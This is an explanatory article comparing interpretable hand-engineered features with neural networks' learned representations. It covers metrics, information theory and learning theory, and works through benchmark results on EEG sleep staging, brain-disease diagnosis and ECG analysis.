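# Interpretable hand-engineered features versus learned representations in predictive accuracy

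## What are hand-engineered features and learned representations?

A predictive model takes an input, such as a photograph, a sound recording or a patient's file, and predicts something not yet known, such as the object in the picture, the word spoken or the chance of a complication after surgery. A first step usually converts the input into a list of numbers, called features, from which the model calculates its prediction. For most of the history of machine learning, people chose the features using their knowledge of the subject. Since the 2010s, they have increasingly trained neural networks to learn the features instead.

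*LFTK* (Lee and Lee, 2023) describes a toolkit of 220 hand-engineered text features and shows some of them alongside a neural network's learned representation of the same short paragraph. The paragraph averages 2.462 syllables per word, has 23 nouns, and scores 23.6 on the Flesch-Kincaid grade level. A reader can check that score by hand, because the formula is 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59. The network's representation includes values such as 0.0492 and −0.0150, and nobody can say what these individual values measure.

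The grade level is a hand-engineered (or handcrafted) feature because a person chose its formula using knowledge of the domain. The other numbers belong to a learned representation, or embedding, which is a vector that a trained neural network computes. Its individual coordinates usually have no stated meaning. A feature is interpretable if a person can state and check its meaning, no matter who or what proposed it. Most, but not all, hand-engineered features are interpretable.

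### Two steps, four combinations

A feature map φ turns the raw input x into a list of numbers φ(x), and a predictor g turns that list into a prediction, so the whole model is g(φ(x)). A person may be able to follow one of these steps but not the other.

An interpretable model usually means a predictor g whose whole calculation a person can follow. Short decision trees and generalized additive models, which add up one curve per variable, are examples. The standard example is the linear model, b + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, because, as Räz (2024) explains in *ML interpretability*, each weight gives the strength of its input, the contributions add, and the same change in an input has the same effect whatever the input values. A black box is a predictor that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

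| | Predictor a person can follow | Black-box predictor |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretable features** | Logistic regression on brain-wave powers | Hundreds of boosted trees on the same powers |
| **Learned representation** | Linear classifier on an embedding | Neural network from raw signal to answer |

Models that are interpretable in only one part, either the inputs or the computation, cause most of the confusion. Boosting builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. When it uses hand-engineered features, every input has a plain name and every single tree is readable, but the sum of several hundred trees isn't. A person can see what went into the model but not how it produced the answer. A linear classifier on an embedding has the opposite problem. Its arithmetic is transparent, but a doctor can't interpret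 a weight of 0.8 on coordinate 317.

Even a model in the top left cell can be hard to understand. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) worked with child-welfare screeners who received a risk score from a linear model with more than 400 hand-made features. Most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features, one of which read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". The paper concludes that models are "only as interpretable as their features". Räz adds that any model becomes harder to grasp as the number of inputs grows, so the table's categories are matters of degree.

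### One recording, two routes

Sleep staging is a good example because people have done it with both hand-engineered features and learned representations. An expert labels each 30-second stretch of a night's recording, called an epoch, as wake, REM sleep or one of three depths of non-REM sleep (N1 to N3). The main signal is the electroencephalogram (EEG), the voltage at electrodes on the scalp.

In *Do Not Sleep on Traditional Machine Learning*, Van Der Donckt, Van Der Donckt and colleagues (2022) used hand-engineered features. They computed 131 features per window from two EEG channels, one eye-movement channel and one chin-muscle channel. Many are band powers, which measure the signal's energy within a frequency range, such as 1–4 Hz (fast delta) or 8–12 Hz (alpha). Others are entropies, which measure how irregular the signal is. They computed these features over windows of 30, 60 and 90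 seconds, and again for the two epochs on either side, which reduced 75,000 raw data points to 1,048 features. A logistic regression then forms one weighted sum per sleep stage and converts the sums into probabilities. Because the official scoring rules define stages partly by the amount of delta activity, a reader can in principle check whether the weights make sense, though the number of features makes this slow.

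Xie, Bie and colleagues (2026) take the learned route in *SpecBraM*. They trained a network of 51 million parameters on 2,388 hours of EEG without any sleep labels. They hid 30% of the short patches of signal and had the network predict the energy of each hidden patch in five frequency bands from the rest. This is called pretraining, and a large network that developers pretrain on broad data and reuse for many tasks is a foundation model. After pretraining, the network converts each 30-second epoch into a vector of 512 numbers, and a logistic regression uses that vector to assign the sleep stage. A simple model on top of a fixed representation is called a probe. The two routes overlap here, because the band energy that the network learned to predict is a hand-engineered feature. Researchers can also give one predictor both hand-engineered features and learned representations, which they call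 fusion.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose 10 of 100 epochs are REM, and a model finds 6 of them but wrongly labels 2 others as REM. Its accuracy, the share of correct answers, is 94%, only slightly higher than the 90% a model would get by never answering "REM". Two other measures are less misleading when one class is rare.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers in each class. The model gets 6 of 10 REM epochs and 88 of 90 other epochs right, so its balanced accuracy is 0.79, compared with 0.50 for the lazy model. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For REM, precision is the share of epochs flagged as REM that really are REM (6 of 8), and recall is the share of real REM epochs that the model found (6 of 10), which gives an F1 of 0.67. The other class has an F1 of 0.97, so macro-F1 is 0.82,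 compared with 0.47 for the lazy model.

Many medical models output a score instead of a label, and these are usually evaluated by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *LxCIM* (2025) expresses AUROC in symbols as the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An example in *Metrics and scoring*, from the documentation of the scikit-learn software library, has two negatives with scores 0.1 and 0.4 and two positives with scores 0.35 and 0.8. The positive case has the higher score in three of the four positive–negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) adds that no AUROC value by itself makes a model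 useful, since the measure doesn't account for how serious each kind of mistake is.

When the target is a quantity, such as age, papers often report R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean). For true values 3, −0.5, 2 and 7 and predictions 2.5, 0, 2 and 8, the squared errors add up to 1.5 and the squared deviations to about 29.2, so R² is 0.95. Always predicting the mean gives an R² of 0, and a model that does worse gets a negative R². One pretrained network that Xie and colleagues tested on drowsiness scored −0.017.

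These numbers mean little unless they come from held-out data, which is data not used to build the model. A lookup table of 1,000 training epochs and their labels would score 100% on those epochs and be useless on the next patient. Each person's epochs also have to be kept together, either all in the training data or all in the held-out data, because epochs from the same sleeper resemble each other. Van Der Donckt and colleagues used a dataset of 20 sleepers, training on 19, testing on the one left out, and repeating this 20 times.

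### Frozen and fine-tuned networks

In such a test, researchers may freeze a pretrained network, so that φ stays fixed and only the probe learns from the labels. Or they may fine-tune the network by continuing to train it on the task, which changes φ too.

Whether a network is frozen or fine-tuned matters a good deal. On ISRUC, a sleep dataset, the network of Xie and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy of 0.792 frozen and 0.811 fine-tuned. The fine-tuned version also had a small extra network that combined 20 consecutive epochs, so some of the gain may come from context. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) compared many EEG networks on 23 tasks. The best fine-tuned network averaged 59.05% balanced accuracy, and the best frozen one, a different network, averaged 54.33%. Of 325 pairs of networks, 80 changed order between the two settings. The absolute scores are probably slightly too high, because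 the training settings were those that did best on test data in one of three runs, but that is unlikely to explain why a quarter of the pairs changed order.

Freezing also changes the comparison with small networks built for one task. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), most EEG foundation models outranked two such networks after fine-tuning. When the models were frozen, only five outranked the better network. A claim that embeddings beat or lose to band powers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers froze or fine-tuned the model.

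### How learned features took over, and where they didn't

Around 2010, image-recognition systems typically used hand-engineered features such as the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which measures how strongly the edges in each patch of a picture run in each direction. Speech recognisers used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC), a compact summary of the spectrum of a short slice of sound, on a scale modelled on human hearing. In 2012, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had trained directly on pixels won the ImageNet recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years the leading vision systems had mostly stopped using designed features. The change was more gradual in speech recognition, where researchers first used neural networks as the predictor with the same designed inputs, and later replaced those inputs with learned ones.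 In language, Word2Vec (2013) gave each word a learned vector, and BERT (2018) made that vector depend on the surrounding sentence.

Some models that learn representations have still used hand-engineered features as training targets. Xie and colleagues point out that the image model MaskFeat learned by predicting the HOG features of hidden regions, and that the speech model HuBERT used clusters of MFCCs as targets in its first round of training.

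Outside vision and language, learned representations replaced hand-engineered features much less completely. Those two fields had enormous amounts of data, whereas expert labels for EEG are scarce, and the sleep datasets that Van Der Donckt and colleagues used cover between 20 and 78 people each. There may also be little accuracy left to gain in sleep scoring, since human scorers agree with each other on about 83% of epochs. Pretraining on unlabelled recordings, which should help with the shortage of labels, has so far helped unevenly. *NeuroAtlas* (Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen networks on 42 EEG datasets. Networks pretrained on EEG did not consistently beat networks pretrained on other kinds of time series, and in seizure detection the average performance of most of them was close to that of a network with random weights.

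Hand-engineered features are still used for some text tasks. Lee and Lee note that many smaller languages lack a good pretrained encoder, and that tasks such as judging reading difficulty depend on syntax and structure as well as meaning. In tabular data, the columns are already meaningful variables such as age or income, so people have done much of the feature engineering before a model is trained, and a neural network has less to learn.

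### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

Everything so far concerns models that a person can follow because someone built them that way. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, call this intrinsic interpretability, and contrast it with post-hoc methods, which people apply to a finished model. (The vocabulary is a mess. These physicists use "explainability" for the link between a model and domain knowledge, while many other writers use it for post-hoc methods.)

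*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) reviews the common post-hoc tools. LIME fits a small linear model to the black box's behaviour around one input. SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory to divide a prediction among the features. Neither changes the black box. Critics object that such local approximations don't capture how the whole model works, and that slight changes to an input can produce a misleading explanation.

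How easy a post-hoc explanation is to interpret also depends on the model's features. Zytek and colleagues describe SHAP explanations for six clinicians who wanted to predict complications after heart surgery. Some of the features summarized a signal over time, and these were harder to interpret than the signal itself. SHAP applied to an embedding would divide credit for the prediction among coordinates that have no names.

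### Two questions about cost

People often ask whether interpretability reduces accuracy, and they usually cite Leo Breiman for the view that it does and Cynthia Rudin for the view that it doesn't. The two-step scheme splits this into two questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether using interpretable features lowers accuracy. We can test this by holding the predictor g fixed and changing the representation φ. Xie and colleagues did this on ISRUC with the same kind of logistic regression. Balanced accuracy was 0.764 on a rich set of hand-engineered features, 2.8 percentage points lower than the 0.792 on the frozen embedding.

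The other question is whether interpretable predictors reduce accuracy, which can be tested by holding the representation φ fixed and changing the predictor g. Van Der Donckt and colleagues gave the same 1,048 features to boosted trees and to logistic regression. On the Montreal sleep dataset, the trees had a macro-F1 of 0.817 and logistic regression had 0.807. On their smallest dataset, logistic regression was ahead on macro-F1 (0.809 to 0.802) but behind on plain accuracy (0.857 to 0.864). Comparing a fine-tuned network with a logistic regression on band powers changes both φ and g, so a gap between them can't be attributed to either change alone.

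## Do hand-engineered features lose information, and can they still help?

Van Der Donckt and colleagues turned 75,000 raw data points into 1,048 sleep features. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that this couldn't have added any information about the sleep stage. Features can still make predictions more accurate, because accuracy depends on how much of the signal's information a particular predictor can learn to use from a limited number of examples.

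### The data processing inequality

Mutual information, I(x; y), measures how much knowing the input x reduces uncertainty about the target y. If two classes are equally common, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and an input that always settles the class has a mutual information of 1 bit with it. For any feature map φ that works on x alone,

I(φ(x); y) ≤ I(x; y).

A feature φ(x) computed from an input x can't contain more information about the target than x does, because anyone who has x can compute φ(x). Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a matching result about accuracy with two classes. A classifier that uses the true class probabilities and always picks the likelier class makes at least as many errors on φ(x) as on x.

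The inequality applies to learned representations too. Each layer of a neural network computes its output from the layer before, so information about the target can only stay the same or shrink along the way. Pretraining doesn't change this. A foundation model's embedding of a 30-second epoch contains no more information about the sleep stage than those 30 seconds of signal, however many hours of other people's sleep went into training the network. Nor does the inequality tell us which kind of feature is better. Band powers and an embedding each have at most I(x; y), and either may have more than the other. (How much they share is a separate question, which researchers study with partial information decomposition.)

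The limit holds only for features computed from the same input. Eye-movement features can add information to a network whose only input is EEG, because they come from a different channel.

### An example with power and phase

Suppose a signal consists of 100 independent Gaussian samples with mean zero. Their standard deviation is 1 in class A and 1.3 in class B, and the two classes are equally common. Samples in class B tend to be larger in magnitude but are no more likely to be positive.

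A linear classifier on the raw samples computes their weighted sum and compares it with a cut-off. For any set of weights, the sum has a bell-shaped distribution around zero in both classes, only somewhat wider in class B, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Because of class B's wider tails, the best cut-off gives an accuracy of 53%, barely better than chance.

Mean power, the average of the squared samples, does much better. It is about 1 in class A and 1.69 in class B, with standard deviations of about 0.14 and 0.24, so the two distributions hardly overlap. The best threshold is the point where both classes are equally likely to have produced the signal:

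2 ln 1.3 / (1 − 1/1.3²) ≈ 1.285.

This rule is right about 97% of the time, and no other classifier can beat it. The relative probability of the two classes depends only on the sum of the squared samples, so mean power is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps all the information the 100 samples carry about the class.

Real brain signals can resemble this example. Like many earlier models, *Manifold-regression to predict from MEG/EEG brain signals without source modeling* (2019) treats the target as a function of the power of brain sources, such as a weighted sum of the powers or of their logarithms.

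Now suppose the class depends only on phase. Every signal is a cosine wave of amplitude 0.3 that completes five cycles in 100 samples, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The wave starts at a peak in class A and at a trough in class B. A class B signal therefore has the same distribution as a class A signal with its sign flipped. Squaring removes the sign, so mean power has the same distribution in both classes. A linear classifier on the raw samples now works well, because it can multiply each sample by the height of the class A wave at that point and add the products.

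| What separates the classes | Best linear classifier on raw samples | Best threshold on mean power |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 53% | 97% |
| Phase | 98% | 50% |

The 53% and the 50% have different causes. In the power task, the raw samples contain all the information, and a more flexible predictor could find it. In the phase task, squaring and averaging destroyed the information, and even the largest neural network couldn't recover it from mean power.

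### Information that a predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a kind of information that depends on the predictor. They start from a predictive family V, which is the set of models that someone is able or willing to use, such as all logistic regressions. Each model f takes an input and gives a probability to every possible answer. The remaining uncertainty, H_V(y | x), is the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any model in V can reach, and H_V(y) is the same quantity when the models get no input. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

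I_V(x → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | x).

If V contains every possible model, this is ordinary mutual information. For linear models with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it is R² times the target's variance.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when someone processes the input. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a reader can use almost none of that information until the message is decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024) states that a feature "can only make existing information more usable".

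In the power task, logistic regression gets 0 bits from the raw samples because its best prediction is 50% for every signal. Its slightly better-than-chance accuracy of 53% doesn't add any bits, since the measure scores probabilities. From mean power, it gets about 0.88 of the possible 1 bit. In the phase task, mean power contains no information about the class, so every family V gets 0 bits from it.

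V-information measures information about a particular target. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, without specifying a target. They caution that a high value doesn't guarantee that the structure is relevant to a given task, so V-information is the more direct tool for comparing two sets of features on one prediction problem.

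### Approximation error and estimation error

Usable information describes the best model in a family, but a learning algorithm has to find a good model from a finite set of examples. The error rate of the model it finds has two parts. Approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the class the algorithm searches. Estimation error is the additional error from not finding that model.

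In the power task, linear classifiers on raw samples have an approximation error of 47%, which more data cannot reduce. The approximation error is only 3% for thresholds on mean power, and also for quadratic classifiers on raw samples, which can compute power themselves. But a quadratic classifier has to learn weights for 5,050 squares and products, while the mean-power classifier has to learn one threshold, so the quadratic classifier will typically need far more examples to do as well.

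Turgeman and Tirer prove that this kind of advantage exists at every finite sample size in a simple setting. Their two classes are Gaussian clouds, and the classifier assigns each point to the nearer class average, which it estimates from the training examples. They then project the data onto fewer dimensions while keeping the full distance between the classes. When both classes have the same number of training examples, their formula always gives a lower error after the projection. For example, if 2,000 dimensions are reduced to 1,000 and the class centres are three standard deviations apart, the error with 100 examples per class is 26% before the projection and 20% after it. With 5,000 per class, the figures are 7.5% and 7.1%, and both approach 6.7% as the data grow. The benefit therefore shrinks with more data, and it requires a projection that doesn't discard what separates the classes.

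Frozen embeddings also have estimation error, because the probe still has to be trained. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, analysed 169 pretrained image networks and found that the probe's limited training data had become the largest source of error in the best ones. A network pretrained with SwAV reached 76% accuracy when the probe had all the ImageNet labels, but only 37% with three labelled images per class. One pretrained with MSN reached 74% and 63% in the same two settings. Which embedding is better therefore depends on the number of labels, as it does for hand-engineered features.

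*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that the standard theorems bound only estimation error, which is one part of the total error. A researcher can't use them to learn in advance whether band powers leave out something important about sleep, so finding out requires an experiment.

### When each kind should do better

A hand-engineered feature reduces the number of training examples a predictor needs, because the predictor doesn't have to learn the feature's formula. But its approximation error is low only if the person who chose it understood what separates the classes. Hand-engineered features should therefore do best with few examples and well-understood targets. Learned representations need more data, but nobody has to name the relevant quantity beforehand, so they should do best with plenty of data and targets that nobody can describe. Gambhir and colleagues give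 language as an example, because its precise structure is unknown and very complex.

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, calculated how much knowing a symmetry of the data can reduce the number of training examples needed. Suppose we know that shifting a signal in time, with the end wrapping round to the start, never changes its label. For a signal of d samples, building this knowledge into the features reduces the required number of examples by a factor of d. For a quadratic target and 100 samples, the number falls from the order of 10,000 to the order of 100. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023) finds a matching gain. It shows that a finite set of symmetries multiplies the effective number of examples by the size of the set. Mei and colleagues assume evenly distributed inputs,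 so the reduction may differ on real signals. Convolutional networks also benefit from this knowledge, because their designers built shifts into the architecture and left the rest to training.

Differentially private training provides a test of the small-data prediction. It adds noise to each update so that the finished model reveals little about any one record, which makes learning from the data harder. In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Tramèr and Boneh (2020) compared hand-engineered and learned features under this kind of training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A linear model on hand-engineered wavelet features reached 67.0% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for an earlier network trained from pixels at the same privacy level. Networks trained from pixels needed about ten times as much data to outperform the wavelet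 features.

Features a network learned from public, unlabelled images did far better than either, reaching 92.7% under stricter privacy. *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Differentially Private Learning* (2022) also found learned features more effective than the wavelet features. So a shortage of labelled examples is a much weaker reason to use hand-engineered features when someone can pretrain a network on similar data.

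Formal results also favour learned features. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) proved that a linear model can need exponentially many features if someone has to fix them before seeing the data. Results of this type used to assume a specific input distribution, but *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) removed that assumption. In Barzilai's task, the input has m blocks of yes/no variables, and the answer is positive if at least one block satisfies its own hidden rule. A two-layer network learns the task in time that grows roughly like exp(m^(2/3)), ignoring logarithmic factors, while a linear predictor needs a number of fixed features that grows at least like 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0.

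The theorem is weaker evidence against hand-engineered features than it may seem, because it requires one list of features to work for every possible set of hidden rules. A person who knew the rules could write a single feature that solves the task. Barzilai also wired the network to match the blocks, so human design helped the network too.

### The statistical cost of requiring an interpretable model

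The same split helps with the question of whether interpretable predictors are less accurate. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) assume only that someone can judge whether each model in a class H is interpretable, without defining interpretability themselves. They call the set of interpretable models H_I. The learning algorithm then picks the model with the fewest training errors, either from H or from H_I.

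Because H_I is part of H, its best model can't be better than the best model in H, so approximation error stays the same or rises. But a smaller class has fewer ways to fit noise. With m training examples, estimation error is, with high probability, at most on the order of √(D/m), where D is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible labelling. D is never larger for H_I than for H. Requiring interpretability improves accuracy if estimation error falls by more than approximation error rises, and reduces accuracy if it falls by less. When m is much larger than D, estimation error is already close to zero, so an improvement is unlikely.

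The smaller class can still have the higher estimation error. If H contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can shrink like D/m, which is much faster than √(D/m). Suppose m is 10,000 examples, D is 100 for H and 10 for H_I, and only H contains a nearly perfect model. Ignoring constants, the bounds are 0.01 for H and about 0.03 for H_I, so the interpretable class may have both higher approximation error and higher estimation error.

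Interpretability can also make a good model harder to compute. Dziugaite and colleagues consider rules of the form "A₁ or A₂ or A₃", where each part is a list of conditions that must all hold. A person can read such a rule, but no algorithm can reliably learn one in polynomial time unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The problem becomes tractable if the learner may rewrite the rule as one long "and" over groups of three conditions. With 100 yes/no variables there are 8 million such groups, so the result may be unreadable. The rewritten rule can give the same answers as the short one, so requiring readability here increases computing time without raising approximation error.

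*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) adopts this view of interpretability as a constraint and concludes that a trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. (Rudin's Rashomon argument is that an interpretable one often exists.)

Dziugaite and colleagues analyse binary classification in which the training examples and future cases come from the same distribution. They also assume that the judgement of which models are interpretable doesn't depend on the training data. This assumption is demanding because people often look at a fitted model before deciding whether they understand it. The paper leaves open the case where the judgement does depend on the training data.

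The results also depend on H_I being a subset of H. This is true when the predictor is restricted, such as to one short decision tree instead of a sum of several hundred, but not when the features change. Logistic regressions on band powers aren't a subset of logistic regressions on an embedding, so replacing the embedding with band powers can raise or lower even the approximation error.

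## Do hand-engineered features match learned ones on brain and heart signals?

Hand-engineered features should do best when labels are few and the target is well understood. Sleep staging fits this description well because its official scoring rules describe much of what to look for. Many brain diseases have no such rules, and heart signals include targets with and without them.

### Sleep staging in 2022

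Van Der Donckt and colleagues built a sleep stager using only features from existing software libraries. They tuned no settings and compared its scores with the published scores of deep networks on four datasets. The scores below are macro-F1 unless marked otherwise. The first score column gives the better of logistic regression and boosted trees, and the second gives the best network trained only on the same dataset.

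| Dataset | People | Hand-engineered features | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep-EDF, first 20 sleepers | 20 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| Sleep-EDF, insomnia drug study | 22 | 0.795 | 0.786 |
| Sleep-EDF, all 78 sleepers (accuracy) | 78 | 0.831 | 0.840 |
| Montreal archive | 62 | 0.817 | 0.847 |

The paper concludes that the engineered features are "on par" with what deep networks learn internally. This is fair for the two smaller datasets but slightly overstates how well the features do on the two larger ones. The paper also claims to beat earlier work on the first dataset, but its score of 0.810 came from a model trained on 58 other sleepers. The best feature model only tied with the earlier models when it was trained on the same data.

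The comparison also gave the features an advantage, because they included a chin-muscle channel while most of the networks used EEG alone or EEG with eye movements. Without the chin channel, logistic regression fell from 0.809 to 0.803 on the first dataset, and boosted trees fell from 0.817 to 0.809 on the Montreal one. These differences are small, and nobody could test them for statistical significance because most of the earlier papers didn't publish scores for each sleeper.

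Still, a linear model came within a few points of networks with 1,000 to 10,000 times as many parameters. Much of this is due to the features themselves. When the researchers compressed all 1,048 into the two combinations that varied most, without using any labels, every sleep stage except N1 formed a fairly distinct cluster.

Newer networks have a modest lead over good hand-engineered features. On ISRUC, Xie and colleagues' 2026 network beat them by about three percentage points when frozen and about five when fine-tuned.

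*EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap. On Sleep-EDFx, the source of three of the four datasets above, its hand-engineered baseline had a balanced accuracy of 51.8%, compared with 72.3% for the best foundation model and 78.7% for the best small network trained from scratch. But the baseline was a linear classifier on the power spectrum, with none of the entropies, neighbouring epochs or extra channels that Van Der Donckt and colleagues used, so its score is a poor measure of how well hand-engineered features can do on this task.

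### Diagnosing brain disease

Sleep staging is unusual in following standard rules. *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025) covered 11 clinical tasks from 14 datasets, and most were diagnoses that no standard rule defines. It compared three fine-tuned foundation models, BENDR, Neuro-GPT and LaBraM, with two simple classifiers trained on hand-engineered features such as band powers, entropies and wavelet coefficients. The classifiers were linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which separates classes with a weighted sum, and a support vector machine (SVM). No person appeared in both the training and the test data.

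The table gives balanced accuracy for the better of the two feature models and the best of the three networks.

| Task | Samples | Hand-engineered features | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 46 | 0.717 | 0.740 |
| Schizophrenia | 76 | 0.679 | 0.545 |
| Mild traumatic brain injury | 177 | 0.813 | 0.740 |
| Parkinson's, unseen dataset | 309 | 0.654 | 0.673 |
| Parkinson's, all datasets | 423 | 0.658 | 0.687 |
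| Epilepsy | 2,041 | 0.531 | 0.740 |
| Abnormal recording | 2,993 | 0.722 | 0.838 |
| Artifact or not | 357,568 | 0.745 | 0.756 |
| Type of artifact | 357,568 | 0.437 | 0.430 |
| Sleep stage | 1,363,520 | 0.671 | 0.192 |
| Seizure | 3,527,072 | 0.572 | 0.588 |

(The last four tasks divide long recordings into short segments. The 1.36 million sleep samples come from only 22 people.)

Hand-engineered features beat the networks on four tasks, but only two of those leads are informative. Of the other two, the lead on artifact types is less than one percentage point, and the lead on sleep stages is over networks that did little better than guessing among six classes, although other networks stage sleep well. Kastrati and colleagues suspect that the networks couldn't use electrode channels they hadn't seen in pretraining. That is a practical weakness, but it is little evidence of whether a network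 can learn sleep stages.

The remaining two wins, on brain injury and schizophrenia, came from small datasets, as theory predicts. They are also uncertain. LaBraM's score on brain injury had a standard deviation of 0.173 across five training runs, more than twice the gap between its score and LDA's. The networks' two large wins, on epilepsy and abnormal recordings, came from datasets with thousands of recordings.

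The paper also concludes that simple models hold up particularly well under clinical distribution shift, where the test patients differ systematically from the training patients, for example because another hospital recorded them. Its only test on an entirely unseen dataset supports this only weakly. LDA and the SVM, which both use hand-engineered features, scored 0.654 and 0.596 on Parkinson's disease in that test, while two of the networks scored 0.673.

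### Two kinds of baseline

Benchmarks often report that foundation models fail to beat "simple" or "traditional" baselines. These baselines are sometimes hand-engineered features and sometimes small networks trained from scratch, which learn their own features. Losing to a small network casts doubt on the benefit of pretraining, but it doesn't show whether hand-engineered features are better than learned ones.

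Liu and colleagues tested 12 foundation models and seven small networks on 13 datasets, along with one hand-engineered pipeline chosen for each task. For imagined movement, for instance, they used common spatial patterns, which combine the electrode signals so that their power differs as much as possible between two classes. A person chose the formula, but its weights come from labelled data.

The hand-engineered pipelines did poorly when models had to work on new people. On all 12 datasets where Liu and colleagues tested one, at least one of the seven small networks did better. Picking the best of seven after seeing the results favours the networks, so results for individual networks are more informative. EEGNet, a compact network from 2018, beat the features on nine of the 12 datasets. CBraMod, one of the strongest foundation models in the benchmark, beat them on ten when fine-tuned but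 on only six when frozen. So CBraMod's pretrained representation was no more reliable than the hand-engineered features until it was fine-tuned for the task.

Liu and colleagues then trained and tested the models on the same person, using only a small share of that person's data for most tasks. Now the features beat all seven small networks on three of 11 datasets:

- In four-way imagined movement, with fewer than 30 training trials per class, the features scored 60.6% and the best small network 58.7%.
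- In telling mental arithmetic from rest, the scores were 95.6% and 89.1%.
- In a task where people look at one of several flickering lights, they were 98.8% and 72.7%.

The last result is the clearest case of human knowledge replacing data. Each light flickers at its own frequency, and the brain's visual response follows it. The pipeline searches for a combination of electrodes that responds consistently each time the person sees a given light. A network must learn this structure from about a dozen examples of each light. Even on sleep, where the power-spectrum baseline trailed the best small network by 27 points on new people, it trailed by less than six points and beat four of the seven networks when given 10% of a person's own night.

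*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these benchmarks, mostly leaves out hand-engineered features. It includes more than 20,000 evaluations of 30 foundation models and 25 baselines on 57 tasks. Of the baselines, 24 are neural networks and the other is YASA, a sleep stager that uses spectral features. The main finding, that foundation models beat the baselines on most tasks, is therefore almost entirely about pretraining.

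YASA's hand-engineered features were made for sleep and did not transfer to a different task. On a dataset where people imagine moving their left or right hand, YASA scored 50.05% on new people, which is chance. U-Sleep, a neural network also designed for sleep, scored 75.9%. Training could change the features U-Sleep computes, but YASA's formulas were fixed.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much pretraining helps with different amounts of labelled data, by training ten networks both from their pretrained weights and from random ones. Pretraining helped least where labels were scarcest, raising the average score by 0.4 percentage points with 2% of the labels and by 8.2 with all of them. On photographs, Tramèr and Boneh found that pretrained features removed most of the reason to use hand-engineered ones. EEG pretraining hasn't yet done so, which leaves more reason to use hand-engineered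 features when labels are scarce.

Hand-engineered features may become less competitive as learned models are pretrained on more data. When Chen and colleagues pretrained one architecture on 30,000 hours of EEG instead of 600, its score on new people after fine-tuning rose by 4.2 points.

### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, usually through 12 leads, each measuring it from a different direction. Every normal beat has a small P wave as the upper chambers activate, a sharp QRS complex as the lower chambers activate, and a T wave as the lower chambers recover. Cardiologists have measured the heights of these waves and the intervals between them for a century, and ECG machines now make these measurements automatically.

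Some rhythm diagnoses follow almost directly from these measurements. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers quiver instead of contracting, so the P waves disappear and the time between beats becomes irregular. In a 2017 competition run by PhysioNet, an archive of medical recordings, teams had to detect the condition in short single-lead recordings, with 8,528 examples for training. The four teams that tied for first place, with an average F1 of 0.83, all used hand-engineered features. One entry, by Zabihi and colleagues, used 150 such features in a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

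Cardiologists can't read some other targets from an ECG, such as the ejection fraction. This is the share of the blood in the left ventricle that the heart pumps out with each beat, and doctors measure it with ultrasound. One might expect features based on cardiologists' measurements to predict rhythm well and ejection fraction poorly.

Two studies that each tested both kinds of features on the same patients support a different conclusion. *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ten-second recordings labeled by cardiologists. *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction from the electrocardiogram* (Hughes, Somani and colleagues, 2024) used 40,994 ECGs from Stanford, each paired with an ultrasound scan. All scores are AUROC.

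| Task | Recordings | Hand-engineered features | Network on the raw trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm (PTB-XL) | 21,837 | 0.890 | 0.957 |
| Diagnosis (PTB-XL) | 21,837 | 0.855 | 0.937 |
| Wave shape (PTB-XL) | 21,837 | 0.757 | 0.896 |
| Low ejection fraction (Stanford) | 40,994 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

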